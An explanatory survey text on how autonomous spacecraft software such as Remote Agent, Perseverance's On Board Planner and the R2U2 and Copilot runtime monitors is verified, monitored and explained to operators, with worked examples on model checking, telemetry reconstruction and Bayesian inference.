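The Remote Agent Experiment was the first significant AI software to fly in space. In 1999, it ran on NASA's Deep Space One probe for two periods totalling about 48 hours. It consisted of a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed faults and worked out how to recover from them.

Before the flight, researchers examined the executive with a model checker called SPIN and found several concurrency bugs, which are errors that appear only when programs running at the same time take their steps in a certain order. In an invented example, one program handles faults and sleeps when there are none, while another reports faults and wakes the first.

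| Step | Fault handler | Fault reporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for new faults and finds none | |
| 2 | | Records a fault and sends a wake-up signal |
| 3 | Goes to sleep | |

The signal comes too early to have any effect, so the handler goes to sleep while a fault is waiting. If the reporter had acted before step 1 or after step 3, the handler would have dealt with the fault. Engineers could test this software thousands of times without hitting the bad order. A model checker tries every order, so given the rule G(fault → F handled), it would return the bad one as a counterexample.

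*AI for Science in Space* (2026), a survey, describes an execution problem that still occurred in flight and needed attention from the ground. Model checking can miss a fault that lies outside the model or breaks no written rule. Researchers later used formal methods to isolate the problem in a Java program that stood in for the flight code, according to Chien.

This was an early attempt to explain a spacecraft's behaviour with formal tools. A counterexample from a stand-in program is a good candidate explanation because it lists the steps that lead to the failure. But the stand-in might fail for a reason that does not apply to the flight code, so engineers also have to check that the telemetry matches those steps.

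The team tested the planner differently, by checking its plans automatically. Some checks came from a logical specification derived from the planner's own model, and others came from flight rules, which are the limits operators must respect to keep a spacecraft safe. The flight rules are important because a specification derived from a model also contains the model's mistakes. If the model left out the time an engine needs to warm up, for example, the specification would too, and a plan that fired a cold engine would pass.

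### Earth Observing One

The Autonomous Sciencecraft software on NASA's Earth Observing One satellite analysed images on board and changed the satellite's plan to take more images of what it found. NASA approved it as a six-month demonstration, but it worked so well that the mission used it as its main operations software from 2004 to 2017.

A safety review covered more than 80 ways incorrect operation could harm the satellite. The team then used several layers of protection, each able to enforce the same flight rules. The table shows how this might work for an invented rule that the camera must never point near the Sun.

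| Layer | Possible protection |
|---|---|
| Operating procedures | Operators never request such an image |
| Planner | Rejects any schedule that contains one |
| Executive | Checks the direction just before it sends the command |
| Basic flight software | Refuses the command |
| Hardware | Closes a shutter |

If each of the five layers missed one unsafe command in ten, and their failures were independent, only one in 100,000 would get past them all. The layers were not fully independent, because the team generated the executive's checks automatically from the planner's descriptions of activities and resources. If a description contained the wrong limit, both layers would apply it. The generated checks could still catch a bug in the planner's code, or a change in the satellite's condition after the planner had made the schedule.

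Like the rover's battery and storm rules, layers also make it harder to explain why the system acted as it did. If several layers would have blocked a command, the operator needs a record of which acted first, but a shutter that closes by itself may leave very little in the log.

The team also ran several static code analysers on all the software. These programs look for errors in code without running it, such as a reference to the wrong part of memory. According to Chien, most anomalies during the mission were not errors of this type but systems engineering problems that showed up in the software. The analysers may be part of the reason, since they could have caught many programming errors before launch. But they can't detect a mistake that depends on how the satellite is supposed to work, because they have no description of its intended behaviour.

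### How little of this was formal

Chien finds that testing and informal methods made up most of the effort on every mission in the review. With a few exceptions, the only formal method engineers used was static analysis.

| Software | Spacecraft | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Deep Space One | Model checking of the executive, plan checks from a logical specification |
| Autonomous Sciencecraft | Earth Observing One | Static analysis, generated checks during operation |
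| CASPER, a planner | IPEX, a CubeSat | Static analysis |
| WATCH, which analyses images | Mars Exploration Rovers | Static analysis |
| AEGIS, which picks targets for instruments | Mars Exploration Rovers, Curiosity, Perseverance | Static analysis |
| Flight software in general | Curiosity | Model checking of critical code, code generated from specifications, four static analysers |
| On Board Planner | Perseverance | Static analysis |

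Static analysis is useful, but it contributes almost nothing to explaining an autonomous decision. It checks rules that apply to nearly any program, such as never dividing by zero. An operator who asks why a rover stopped needs to know about rules specific to that rover, such as "never drive with a low battery".

The entry for the On Board Planner is slightly uncertain. Parjan and Gaines write that developers of Perseverance's flight software, including some who worked on the planner, used model checking and static analysis, but neither Chien's review nor *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists model checking among the methods used for the planner itself.

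### Testing the On Board Planner

The planner's developers proved one property by hand, that the scheduler always finishes. Each part of the algorithm processes a limited amount of input, and the developers had replaced a numerical search with a table lookup, which always finishes in constant time. Reich and Chien class this analysis as informal, but it covers every run, which testing cannot do. A scheduler that never finished could deprive other critical software of processor time. The developers aimed to keep each round of scheduling under about 30 seconds.

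The team relied on tests for almost everything else. Even if each of the roughly 16 scheduling rounds in a day had only two possible outcomes, a day could unfold in 65,536 ways. The team therefore mainly tested one capability at a time, such as heating or waking up, instead of testing whole scenarios as was done for Earth Observing One. Reich and Chien explain that scenarios alone were not enough because the rover is more complex than Earth Observing One, its surroundings vary more and its activities are less predictable.

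Parjan and Gaines report that the first release satisfied 154 requirements across 32 verification activities, each a group of related tests. Reich and Chien later counted 35 verification activities, 182 test cases, and 139 requirements and guidance items. The lower number of requirements probably reflects a different way of counting.

The requirements were English sentences with the word "shall", not formulas. Engineers linked each one to its tests in a large table, ran the tests in simulators, and read through the simulated telemetry for anything unexpected. The table helped investigators find the evidence for a requirement, but a program could not use it to check a new trace.

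Parjan and Gaines describe two groups of tests in detail, and both have consequences for explanation.

The first concerns dependencies between activities. Operators can require one activity to wait until another has "finished", which includes failing or running out of time. They can instead require that the other activity has "finished or not been scheduled". The table shows what should happen to activity D, which depends on activity C.

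| What happens to C | D requires "C finished" | D requires "C finished or not scheduled" |
|---|---|---|
| C succeeds | D runs | D runs |
| C runs too long and the rover aborts it | D runs | D runs |
| B runs long and leaves no time for C | **D is left out** | D runs |
| Operators forgot to send C's commands | **D is left out** | D runs |

With the looser condition, the planner can still run later activities when an earlier one is missing. The tests also covered a combination that the rover's driving team planned to use, in which C needed A to succeed and B to finish. When an engineer made A fail, the planner dropped C but still ran the two activities after C.

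One requirement in this group departs from ordinary logic. If a condition refers to an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the last two, the planner treats the condition as false, even if it is negated. Suppose B may run if "A succeeded or X was not scheduled", and X does not exist. The planner treats "X was not scheduled" as false, even though it is true, so B can run only if A succeeded. This is probably a sensible precaution, because it prevents a mistyped activity number from accidentally allowing something to run. But an explanation program that used ordinary logic would classify B as free to run, and would then look for the wrong reason why it didn't.

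The second group of tests concerns the limit on how many activities the planner considers at once. Operators can send up to 100, and the planner adds those over the limit as places become free. In one test with 20 activities and a limit of ten, it scheduled the first ten by priority, then the next five once it had committed to five of those, and then the last five. Relay passes did not count towards the limit.

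In another test, one activity's time window had already passed when the plan began. The first schedule included the activity ranked eleventh by priority, which showed that the expired activity had not taken up a place.

An activity can therefore be missing from a schedule because the planner has not considered it yet, even if nothing conflicts with it. A program that searched for conflicting constraints might find a real conflict that the planner had never tested, and give the operator a plausible explanation that was not the actual reason the activity was missing.

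The campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several critical ones involved heating, which is difficult because the planner must predict temperatures, share heat between activities and keep some equipment warm while the rover's main computer is asleep. Engineers either corrected the software and repeated the test, or gave operators a workaround such as a new flight rule. If they added a rule, the reason for a later restriction on a plan may be in an old test report instead of the planner's code.

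### The flight record

JPL introduced the planner in stages. As Chien describes in a 2025 talk, the team tried it on a full-size copy of the rover on Earth in 2022, then ran three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff completed training before the planner took over that October.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols, with 10,688 rounds of scheduling and 11,864 user-requested activities. By December, according to Chien, it had passed 700 sols. As of September 2025, no anomaly had forced the mission to return to fixed sequences, though it did return to them for about three weeks in late 2023 during solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars.

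This is good evidence that the rover is safe with the planner in control, at least in the conditions it has met so far. It is weaker evidence that the planner itself makes no serious mistakes, because the rover has separate fault protection and operators check every plan before sending it.

The planner has also made the rover more productive. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) cites a research paper's finding that science productivity rose by more than 10 percent. In *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026), the developers also report that idle time fell significantly.

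Part of the gain comes from activities that operators mark as optional, which the rover carries out only if it has energy to spare. In an earlier, informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of these activities succeeded, and that they added about 7.7 percent to the activities operators had directly requested. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover needs fewer days just to recharge, so it can finish a series of observations sooner.

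The forecasts made before deployment were higher, but they were for different quantities. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* estimated that the planner could cut energy use by up to 20 percent and complete campaigns of driving and arm work in 25 percent fewer days. None of these figures shows whether individual decisions were correct, since a planner could save energy and still leave out the wrong film.

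Engineers can explain an individual decision by rerunning it. The rover sends home a summary of each schedule with its starting conditions, because a record of every step would take up too much of its data link. Reich and Chien report that a tool called test_gen then runs the flight scheduling code from those conditions and produces a full trace. The trace should be faithful as long as the code and starting conditions match those on Mars.

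### Why missions use so few formal methods

The first of four obstacles Chien identifies is specification. To prove that a planner produces only valid plans, engineers need formal descriptions of the planner's model, its algorithm, and what "valid" means. The last two take a great deal of work and may have no other use. They can also contain mistakes, so somebody has to verify them too.

Space missions are difficult to represent because they combine geometry, continuously changing quantities, and clocks with different resolutions. The On Board Planner simplifies part of the problem by treating temperatures as constant for ten minutes at a time. A proof could do the same, but it would then hold for the real rover only if actual temperatures stayed close to the assumed values. However, Chien notes that practical problems are usually finite, so engineers don't need the most general kinds of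 logic.

The search is tractable if a computer can finish it in a reasonable time. Two programs that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders. With twenty steps each, there are about 138 billion. Model checkers save time by skipping situations they have already examined, but the work still tends to grow exponentially with the size of the software. Engineers can settle for a partial search, which often finds bugs faster than testing does, but finding none does not show that the software is free of them.

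The last obstacle is the expertise that model checking requires. Engineers must know which details of the software to keep in a model and which to leave out so that the search can finish. World-class specialists carried out the model checking on Curiosity's software, and few missions can call on such people.

Chien nevertheless argues that formal methods may be the best chance of making autonomous software reliable, because the number of test cases grows very quickly as software becomes more complex, and reviews need more expert time than any project has. Testing also leaves errors behind. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the space shuttle's highly verified software, 1.4 in a broad survey, and 5 to 55 in a survey of military systems. At those rates, the On Board Planner, with about 56,000 lines, would contain about 6, 78, or between 280 and 3,080 defects.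 The rates come from very different software, so they are a poor guide to the planner's actual number of defects.

Perseverance's planner has done well with very little formal verification, but its developers had advantages that other missions may lack. They began testing after about 500 sols of ordinary operation and could use hundreds of real plans. Because they had real data, they dropped a planned series of Monte Carlo tests, which vary conditions at random over many runs. Reich and Chien say those tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa, one of the future missions for which Chien considers AI central, might need its planner from the first day.

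### What has changed since 2022

Etumi and colleagues' pattern catalogue and tools such as LTLGuard have made specifications easier to write, but someone still has to decide what the rules should be.

AI systems can now also write formal proofs, which should reduce the need for expertise. A proof checker tests every step, so it makes no difference whether a specialist or a language model wrote the proof. The engineer still has to understand the statement being proved, but not necessarily the proof.

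Proofs can also avoid some of the searching that makes model checking intractable. Suppose the battery starts above its limit, and no permitted action can take it from above the limit to below it. Then it stays above the limit however long the rover operates, and nobody has to examine each possible day. Finding such an argument is often the hard part, and AI could help. For complicated software, though, the argument may be very long or depend on assumptions about the hardware that engineers can check only by testing.

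The public record of flown software shows little sign of these changes. The only formal methods that Reich and Chien's 2025 account lists for the planner are static analysers and tools that look for errors while the code runs. This is not a fair test of newer techniques, because JPL had designed the planner and done most of the testing for its first release before those techniques became available.

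If proofs became easier to produce, the specification problem would matter more. For example, a flawless proof that a rover obeys the "upon" version of the battery rule would not keep the rover from draining its battery. Specifications will also have to cover new kinds of decisions, such as choosing waypoints with generative AI. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reports that this was done for two drives in December 2025.

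## How do operators work out what happened while they were out of contact?

Engineers can rerun one of Perseverance's schedules because the rover sends home the conditions from which the schedule started. A spacecraft near Neptune would have a much weaker link to Earth and might not be able to send even that much. Its operators would have to infer part of what happened from incomplete telemetry.

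In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022) studied how operators could work out what a spacecraft did while out of contact. They used an imaginary JPL mission that orbits Neptune and repeatedly flies past its moon Triton. A signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, each flyby is short, and the spacecraft cannot stop and wait for help as a rover can. Software on board would therefore decide whether to interrupt the mapping of Triton when it detects a plume, a jet of material rising from the surface.

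### Matching telemetry to thousands of predictions

On a conventional mission, operators send a fixed sequence of commands, predict one outcome and compare the telemetry with it. With a planner on board, many different outcomes may all be acceptable. Castano and colleagues propose this workflow:

1. Scientists and engineers state their goals, constraints and priorities. A goal can be conditional, such as "image the plume if the detector finds that it is still active".
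2. They describe what is uncertain as probabilities, such as how many plumes there are, how long an activity takes and how often the camera fails.
3. A program draws values from these probabilities and simulates the flyby using the same planning software as the spacecraft. It does this thousands of times and groups similar outcomes into clusters.
4. The team examines the clusters, especially those that come close to a limit, and adjusts the goals until it is satisfied. It then sends the goals to the spacecraft.
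5. After the flyby, operators look for the cluster that best matches the telemetry.

Suppose the operators want images of a plume, if it is still active, and of two older features, A and B. They rank A above B. The table shows invented results for 10,000 simulated flybys.

| Cluster | Runs | Plume | A | B | What the runs have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,600 | imaged | imaged | – | The plume is active, which leaves no time for B |
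| 2 | 3,900 | – | imaged | imaged | The detector finds no plume |
| 3 | 300 | imaged | – | imaged | The camera resets while A is in view |
| 4 | 200 | imaged | – | imaged | The plume images take so long that A passes out of view |

If the spacecraft sends back images of the plume and B but not A, the run matches clusters 3 and 4. The operators then know that they foresaw this outcome, but not which of the two causes produced it. The counts favour a camera reset by three to two, but they depend on the team's estimate of how often the camera fails. A single event record of a reset would settle the question. The proposed software helps operators find such records by listing only events that the matching cluster did not predict and predicted events that did not occur.

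A run that matches no cluster is not necessarily faulty. An outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 10,000 simulations.

A run can also match the predictions while something is wrong. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a planner can hide failing equipment by planning around it. If the battery had lost a tenth of its capacity, for example, the planner might drop a low-priority observation and complete everything else without an error. Operators would notice the problem only if they compared the battery's charge, not just the list of completed activities, with the predictions.

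### Using models to fill the gaps

The telemetry will lack some of the information operators need, because engineering data compete with scientific data for the same link. Castano and colleagues propose estimating the missing values from models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its software. They build these models from two kinds of diagram.

A state effect diagram shows which states of the spacecraft and its surroundings influence which others. For a plume detector, the camera's direction and the presence of a plume would influence the image, and the image and the detector's threshold would influence the result. The diagram divides one large modelling problem into small ones, each involving only a few states, and contains no equations.

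A goal elaboration diagram shows how the software's goals lead to its actions. In the study's example, software adjusts a magnetometer's sampling rate in response to its readings. Suppose the software raises the rate when the magnetic field varies strongly. If the telemetry shows that the rate went up but the readings are missing, operators can infer that the field was probably varying strongly.

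The two diagrams provide the structure of a factor graph, a network of quantities linked by factors. Each factor is a function that scores how well a few values fit together. The probability of a complete account of what happened is proportional to the product of all the scores:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

Suppose the magnetometer reads 10, 11, 40 and then 12. The graph has a factor for each reading, which favours field strengths close to that reading, and a factor for each pair of neighbouring times, which favours gradual change. No gradual change fits all four readings, so every account that accepts them all scores badly. The software also tries treating a reading as faulty and disconnecting it from the graph. When it disconnects the 40, the other three readings fit well, so a faulty reading is the most likely explanation. Disconnecting a reading must carry a penalty, because otherwise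 the software could always improve the fit by ignoring data.

The answer depends on the model's assumption that the field changes gradually. One of the study's scenarios is a search for magnetic reconnection, in which field lines suddenly join up. If the model did not allow for such events, the software might discard the reading the scientists were hoping for.

Goal elaboration diagrams work best for planners that explicitly try to achieve the goals people give them. They work less well for planners that rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, which link goals and actions more loosely. Perseverance's greedy scheduler, for example, can leave out a camera activity that would have fitted. If operators used a diagram based on the assumption that the scheduler includes every activity it can, they would wrongly infer an obstacle, such as a broken camera.

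For such planners, Castano and colleagues suggest putting the flight code into the model as a black box. This reproduces the planner's behaviour more accurately but makes it harder to understand. To find the cause of a decision they observed, operators would have to run the code from many possible starting conditions and see which ones lead to that decision.

### What silence from a detector means

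Castano and colleagues ask how an operator should interpret a detector that reports no plume. There may be no plume, or the detector may have missed it because of a fault or a wrong setting. The following example uses invented numbers. Before the first pass over the site, the operators believe there is:

- a 60 percent chance of no plume,
- a 35 percent chance of a plume and a working detector, which misses a plume on 20 percent of passes, and
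- a 5 percent chance of a plume and a dead detector.

The spacecraft makes three passes and the detector stays silent each time. To update the chances, the operators multiply each one by the probability of three silences in that case:

- No plume: 0.60 × 1 = 0.60
- Plume, working detector: 0.35 × 0.2³ = 0.0028
- Plume, dead detector: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

They then divide each result by the total, 0.6528. The table shows the chances after each pass.

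| Silent passes | No plume | Plume, working detector | Plume, dead detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 0.4% | 7.7% |

After three silent passes, there is probably no plume. But if there is one, the detector is about 95 percent likely to be dead. More silence will barely change these probabilities, because a dead detector and an absent plume both produce silence every time. The absence of a plume will remain 12 times as likely as a plume with a dead detector, however many passes the spacecraft makes.

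An engineer deciding whether to test the detector instead needs the overall chance that it is dead, whether or not there is a plume. If plumes don't affect whether the detector works, that chance starts at 12.5 percent and rises to 19 percent after three silent passes.

The calculation assumes that the plume and the detector do not change between passes, and that the passes are independent, so a miss on one does not make a miss on the next more likely. The independence assumption would be wrong if the detector missed the plume because the plume was too faint. In the extreme case, a detector that misses the plume once will miss it every time, so three silent passes would provide no more information than one, and the total chance of a plume would be 16.7 percent instead of 8.1 percent.

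The last assumption is that the detector never gives a false alarm. If a working detector occasionally gave one, a long silence would be a sign that it was dead.

Testing the detector directly would help more than further passes. The spacecraft could run the detector on a stored image that contains a plume and send back the result. If the detector passed, the chance of no plume would rise to about 99.5 percent.

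### Which parts of a decision record to send

Suppose the operators ask why the spacecraft took no close-up images of the site. "The detector's score was 0.31 and the threshold was 0.50" is a recorded reason, which the software wrote down when it made the decision. "There was probably no plume" is an inferred reason, which a program on Earth worked out afterwards from models and incomplete data.

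An inferred reason can be right about Triton but wrong about why the software acted. If someone had accidentally set the threshold to 5.0, the inferred reason might still be that there was no plume, but operators would see the mistake immediately in the recorded threshold. A recorded reason can be faithful to what the software did even if the software was wrong about Triton. Any display that combines recorded and inferred reasons should therefore label each kind.

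Sending every recorded reason in full would take too much bandwidth. Castano and colleagues say that sending every image a detector examined is generally infeasible, and that sending the spacecraft's full state at every round of planning may be too. Their 2023 paper proposes sending compact snapshots of the planner's state instead. Operators already have the goals and a copy of the software, so it makes sense to prioritize small items they cannot reconstruct. The table applies this principle to the Triton mission.

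| Part of the record | Can operators reconstruct it? | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's score, threshold and status | No | Every pass, including silent ones |
| Energy, storage and temperatures at the start of each planning round | Only roughly | A compact snapshot |
| Settings changed on board | No | Every change |
| Start, end and result of each activity | Only roughly | Every activity |
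| Steps in the planner's search | Yes, by rerunning the software | Nothing, unless the rerun disagrees with the telemetry |
| Images in which the detector found no plume | No | A few samples |

The detector's score, threshold and status might take up ten bytes, while a one-megabyte image is 100,000 times larger. To rerun the planner accurately, operators would also need any random numbers it used.

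The spacecraft can store the rest in case operators ask for it. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) describes this at its highest level of autonomy, where the spacecraft makes its own plans and reports on them when asked. But operators may not realise they need a record until several flybys later, by which time the spacecraft may have overwritten it. An onboard monitor could mark unusual decisions so that the spacecraft keeps their records longer.

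### Trying the tools with operators

Castano and colleagues tested their workflow with six people. Two were members of the project team who already knew the scenario, and four worked on JPL flight projects. Over three days, the participants chose goals, reviewed simulated outcomes and analysed the results of a flyby. The tools were click-through prototypes, which a member of the study team operated at the participants' request.

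The participants planned to image a newly discovered plume if it still existed. During the simulated flyby, the spacecraft found and imaged the plume, but the researchers introduced a camera reset. As a result, the spacecraft photographed only one of the two older features, the less important one, and the participants had to work out what had happened.

The researchers report that participants could generally complete their tasks. One spacecraft engineer thought that, before the full data arrived, operators could compare the clusters to get an idea of what the planner had chosen. The autonomy engineer relied almost entirely on a timeline and its warning messages, and made little use of the diagram of goals.

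The most detailed findings concern planning. The scientists first assumed they could fit in only two of three observations. Later simulations showed a 2 percent chance of completing all three, and one scientist said the team could have had "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing". Another scientist saw their observation's chance of success fall from almost 100 percent to 70 percent and felt that a new observation had compromised it. The scientists also moved from discussing which observations to include to discussing how to rank them.

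This study can suggest improvements to the design, but it provides almost no evidence that operators would explain a real decision correctly. The researchers did not report how often participants found the right cause or how long it took, and they did not compare the prototypes with existing tools. Two of the six participants had helped develop the project. Even if all six had been a random sample of operators and had found the right cause, the true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as 39 percent. The researchers had not yet connected the factor graph to the prototypes, so the study did not test whether operators can interpret inferred reasons.

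Castano and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a multi-day simulation covering several flybys, again with mock-ups, and reports that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions". Confidence is useful when operators have to prepare the next plan quickly, but their interpretation can still be wrong.

### From prototypes to working software

*Operations for Autonomy* (Rossi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes working software developed by the project. One program shows what the spacecraft planned, what it did and how its resources changed. It uses event records that the planning software already produces, so engineers don't have to change the flight code. A second display shows why the planner scheduled a task at a particular time, by giving the task's priority, the order in which the planner placed the tasks, and the periods allowed by each type of constraint. Crosscheck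 uses similar information to explain a missing activity.

Rossi and colleagues also found that "why" means different things to people in different roles, and that mission teams are reluctant to adopt tools that require new models. They recommend that the operations team include an autonomy engineer who understands both the onboard software and what the planners intended.

The program estimates missing values with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the model predicts a battery charge of 58 percent, give or take 4, and the telemetry shows 52 percent, give or take 2. The measurement has a quarter of the variance, so it gets four times the weight, and the estimate is 53.2 percent. When there is no measurement, the filter uses only the model's prediction, and the estimate becomes less certain. A persistent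 gap between prediction and measurement could reveal the weakening battery that the planner had been working around.

Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano (2024), in another paper titled *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, automated the comparison with the simulations. Their method gives one similarity score for the tasks and another for the spacecraft's states, each with a maximum of 1. It can match two runs even if one is slower or starts later, using a technique developed for recognising speech at different speeds. A run that resembles the simulations is "in family", which replaces the older standard of a run going exactly as predicted.

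They tested the method on an hour-long scenario with 10 tasks, comparing two runs with 150 simulated ones.

| Test run | Mean task score | Mean state score |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to be in family | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Designed to be out of family | 0.0014 | 0.13 |

The method separated the two runs easily, but the second was so different that the test is weak evidence of how well the method handles borderline cases. A set of 150 simulations also has a 22 percent chance of missing an outcome that occurs once in a hundred runs. A real run with that outcome could then look out of family even if nothing had gone wrong.

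Bhamidipati and colleagues also distinguish between whether a task ran correctly and whether it achieved its purpose. For example, a vibrating spacecraft may successfully run the task of taking three pictures, but the observation fails if the pictures are blurred. Their reconstruction records both results, but the similarity score does not yet account for the difference, so a flyby that produced only blurred pictures could still count as in family.

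Hazelrig and colleagues explain that Perseverance's team originally wanted to "simulate the multiverse" of possible outcomes before approving a plan, but now simulates the most likely course of the day and deals with problems as they arise. The rover's constraints usually determine broadly what it will do that day, and the team doesn't write plans that could end in very different ways, such as drilling instead of driving. A Neptune mission would be less able to avoid such plans, because responding to an unexpected plume is one of the main reasons for putting a planner on board.

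Even a well-understood rover is difficult to model consistently. Hazelrig and colleagues report that, as of March 2025, the mission was using three unreconciled power models. Workarounds in the heating software, which operators cannot see, sometimes made the rover appear to break the laws of physics. An operator inferring why the planner dropped an activity could reach different conclusions depending on which power model they used.

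CADRE, a simpler mission using a group of small lunar rovers, may test some of these tools first. *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Chien and colleagues, 2023) reports that the CADRE team had adopted the project's software for specifying goals. Rossi and colleagues listed CADRE among the projects they hoped would use their reconstruction tools. JPL planned for the rovers to reach the Moon in 2026 and operate for about 14 Earth days.

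## What can a monitor on board check and report?

Operators who reconstruct a flyby from incomplete telemetry lack values that the spacecraft had when it acted. A runtime monitor on board can check those values against a rule as they appear and store the result, but it shares a processor with other software and usually can't keep the whole log.

### From a formula to a program

Suppose the rover must not drive once its battery has been low for two minutes. With one reading a minute, this means three low readings in a row, including the current one. The monitor needs only a counter that goes up by one at each low reading, stops at three, and returns to zero when the battery recovers. If the counter is at three and the rover is driving, the rule is broken. The table applies this to the earlier log in which the rover pauses to take a photograph.

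| Minute | low_battery | drive | Counter | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | 0 | kept |
| 1 | true | true | 1 | kept |
| 2 | true | false | 2 | kept |
| 3 | true | true | 3 | **broken** |
| 4 | true | true | 3 | **broken** |
| 5 | true | true | 3 | **broken** |
| 6 | true | false | 3 | kept |

The counter has four possible values, so it fits in two bits however long the mission lasts. If the limit were ten hours instead of two minutes, the counter would take ten bits.

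Many rules about the past use the operator "since". In the definition that Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give, p S q is true if q was true at some step up to now and p has been true at every step after that. A monitor can work out the current value from the previous one:

(p S q) now = q now ∨ (p now ∧ (p S q) one step ago)

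For example, a rule might forbid the rover from driving after a fault until operators clear it. The formula is G(drive → ¬(¬cleared S fault)), and the monitor needs only one bit to record whether a fault is still uncleared. For a longer formula, a program splits the formula into parts, gives each "since" its own bit, and updates the innermost parts first.

A monitor often needs more memory to explain a verdict than to check a rule. If the rover refuses to drive on Friday, the bit shows an uncleared fault, but not which fault it was or that it happened on Tuesday. Engineers who want that information have to store it separately.

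Rules about the future can also delay the verdict. The rover breaks the earlier "whenever" rule, G(low_battery → F[0,2] ¬drive), at minute 3 because it is still driving at minutes 4 and 5. The monitor can't detect this until minute 5. Until then, it has to store the low battery reading from minute 3, and it needs room for three battery readings in all. A monitor that is supposed to prevent a violation therefore needs rules it can check using only past and present data.

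A monitor can never give a final verdict on some rules. As trace A showed, a finite trace can break the battery rule but never confirm it. No finite trace can break or confirm the rule "the computer always eventually sends another heartbeat signal", because a signal might still come after any silence, and any signal might be the last. Bensalem and colleagues recommend replacing "eventually" with a deadline. For example, if each heartbeat must follow the last within ten seconds, eleven seconds of silence break the rule.

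A monitor can also confirm that a system obeyed a rule if the rule applies only for a limited time. The satellite CySat-I, for example, had to keep most of its equipment switched off for the first thirty minutes after its release. Once that time had passed, a monitor could report definitively whether the satellite had complied.

### Copilot: monitors as generated code

NASA uses the language Copilot to write monitors for experimental vehicles. It is unrelated to the Mars scheduler of the same name. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) explains how Copilot's compiler turns a specification into C code. Each stored stream of values becomes a ring buffer, a fixed-length array in which each new value overwrites the oldest. When a condition becomes true, the code calls a function that the engineers have written to respond to it, and can pass values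 to that function.

Their introductory example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings. It turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 21. The monitor stores the five readings in a buffer at four bytes each, so it needs 20 bytes for them, plus a marker for its position in the buffer.

The values that the monitor passes on limit what anyone can later explain. Suppose four readings are 20 degrees and a faulty sensor returns −50 for the fifth. The average is 6, so the heating comes on. The thermostat passes on only the average, so the record "average 6, limit 18" is correct but doesn't show the faulty reading. An engineer could have the monitor pass on all five readings instead. Another monitor in the paper detects when an unmanned aircraft is too close to another aircraft, or soon will be. It passes on no values, so its alarm doesn't show how close the aircraft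 were.

A bug in Copilot's compiler, which translates specifications into C, could make a monitor give the wrong verdict. Scott and colleagues therefore built a verifier that proves, for each monitor, that the C code calls the functions the specification requires at every step, with the right values. During development, it exposed several bugs in Copilot, including a sign function that returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of zero. The proof relies on the C compiler being correct and on the engineers' own functions not overwriting the monitor's memory.

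Copilot monitors checked in this way have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. They warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The team used randomized tests and measuring tools to show that the monitors' time and memory use stayed within bounds.

### R2U2: one monitor, exchangeable rules

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) reads its rules from a file, so engineers can change them without replacing the monitor. This suited Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station that sometimes froze mid-task. Its control system could not distinguish a faulty position sensor in the knee from a strong force on the joint, so the robot had to wait for operators in Houston to find the cause.

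In *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, Kempa, Zhang and colleagues tried to fit R2U2 into the unused part of the chip that controls the knee. Even its smallest configuration was too big, so they redesigned it. They also proved how much memory each part of a formula needs, from which one can calculate that the "whenever" rule needs room for three battery readings. On Robonaut2 hardware lent by NASA, the monitor distinguished the faults in real time without false alarms. It can therefore report the probable cause of a freeze if engineers have written a rule for that cause.

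CySat-I, a CubeSat built by students at Iowa State University, is the best-documented attempt to put R2U2 in orbit. In *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier wrote 22 rules for the satellite's power system. R2U2 checked the rules every five seconds, and a violation triggered a recovery action the team had chosen in advance, such as resetting a data link. In mock launches on the ground, the satellite recovered from eight different faults. R2U2 apparently used 0.8 percent of the computer's two megabytes of program memory.

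A one-second voltage dip can occur between two checks, so the team added a rule that detects such dips by comparing the power system's count of them with the count five seconds earlier. The rule needs one stored number, but it depends on the power system counting correctly, and the mock launches revealed a possible error in the manufacturer's firmware for this function. When the rule fires, the monitor can report that the count rose, but not whether the voltage fell.

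The team planned to launch the satellite with R2U2 on board in 2022. Iowa State University reports that it was released from the space station on 9 October 2024, that nobody was able to communicate with it, and that it re-entered the atmosphere on 14 January 2025. If R2U2 detected the fault that prevented communication, the result never reached the ground.

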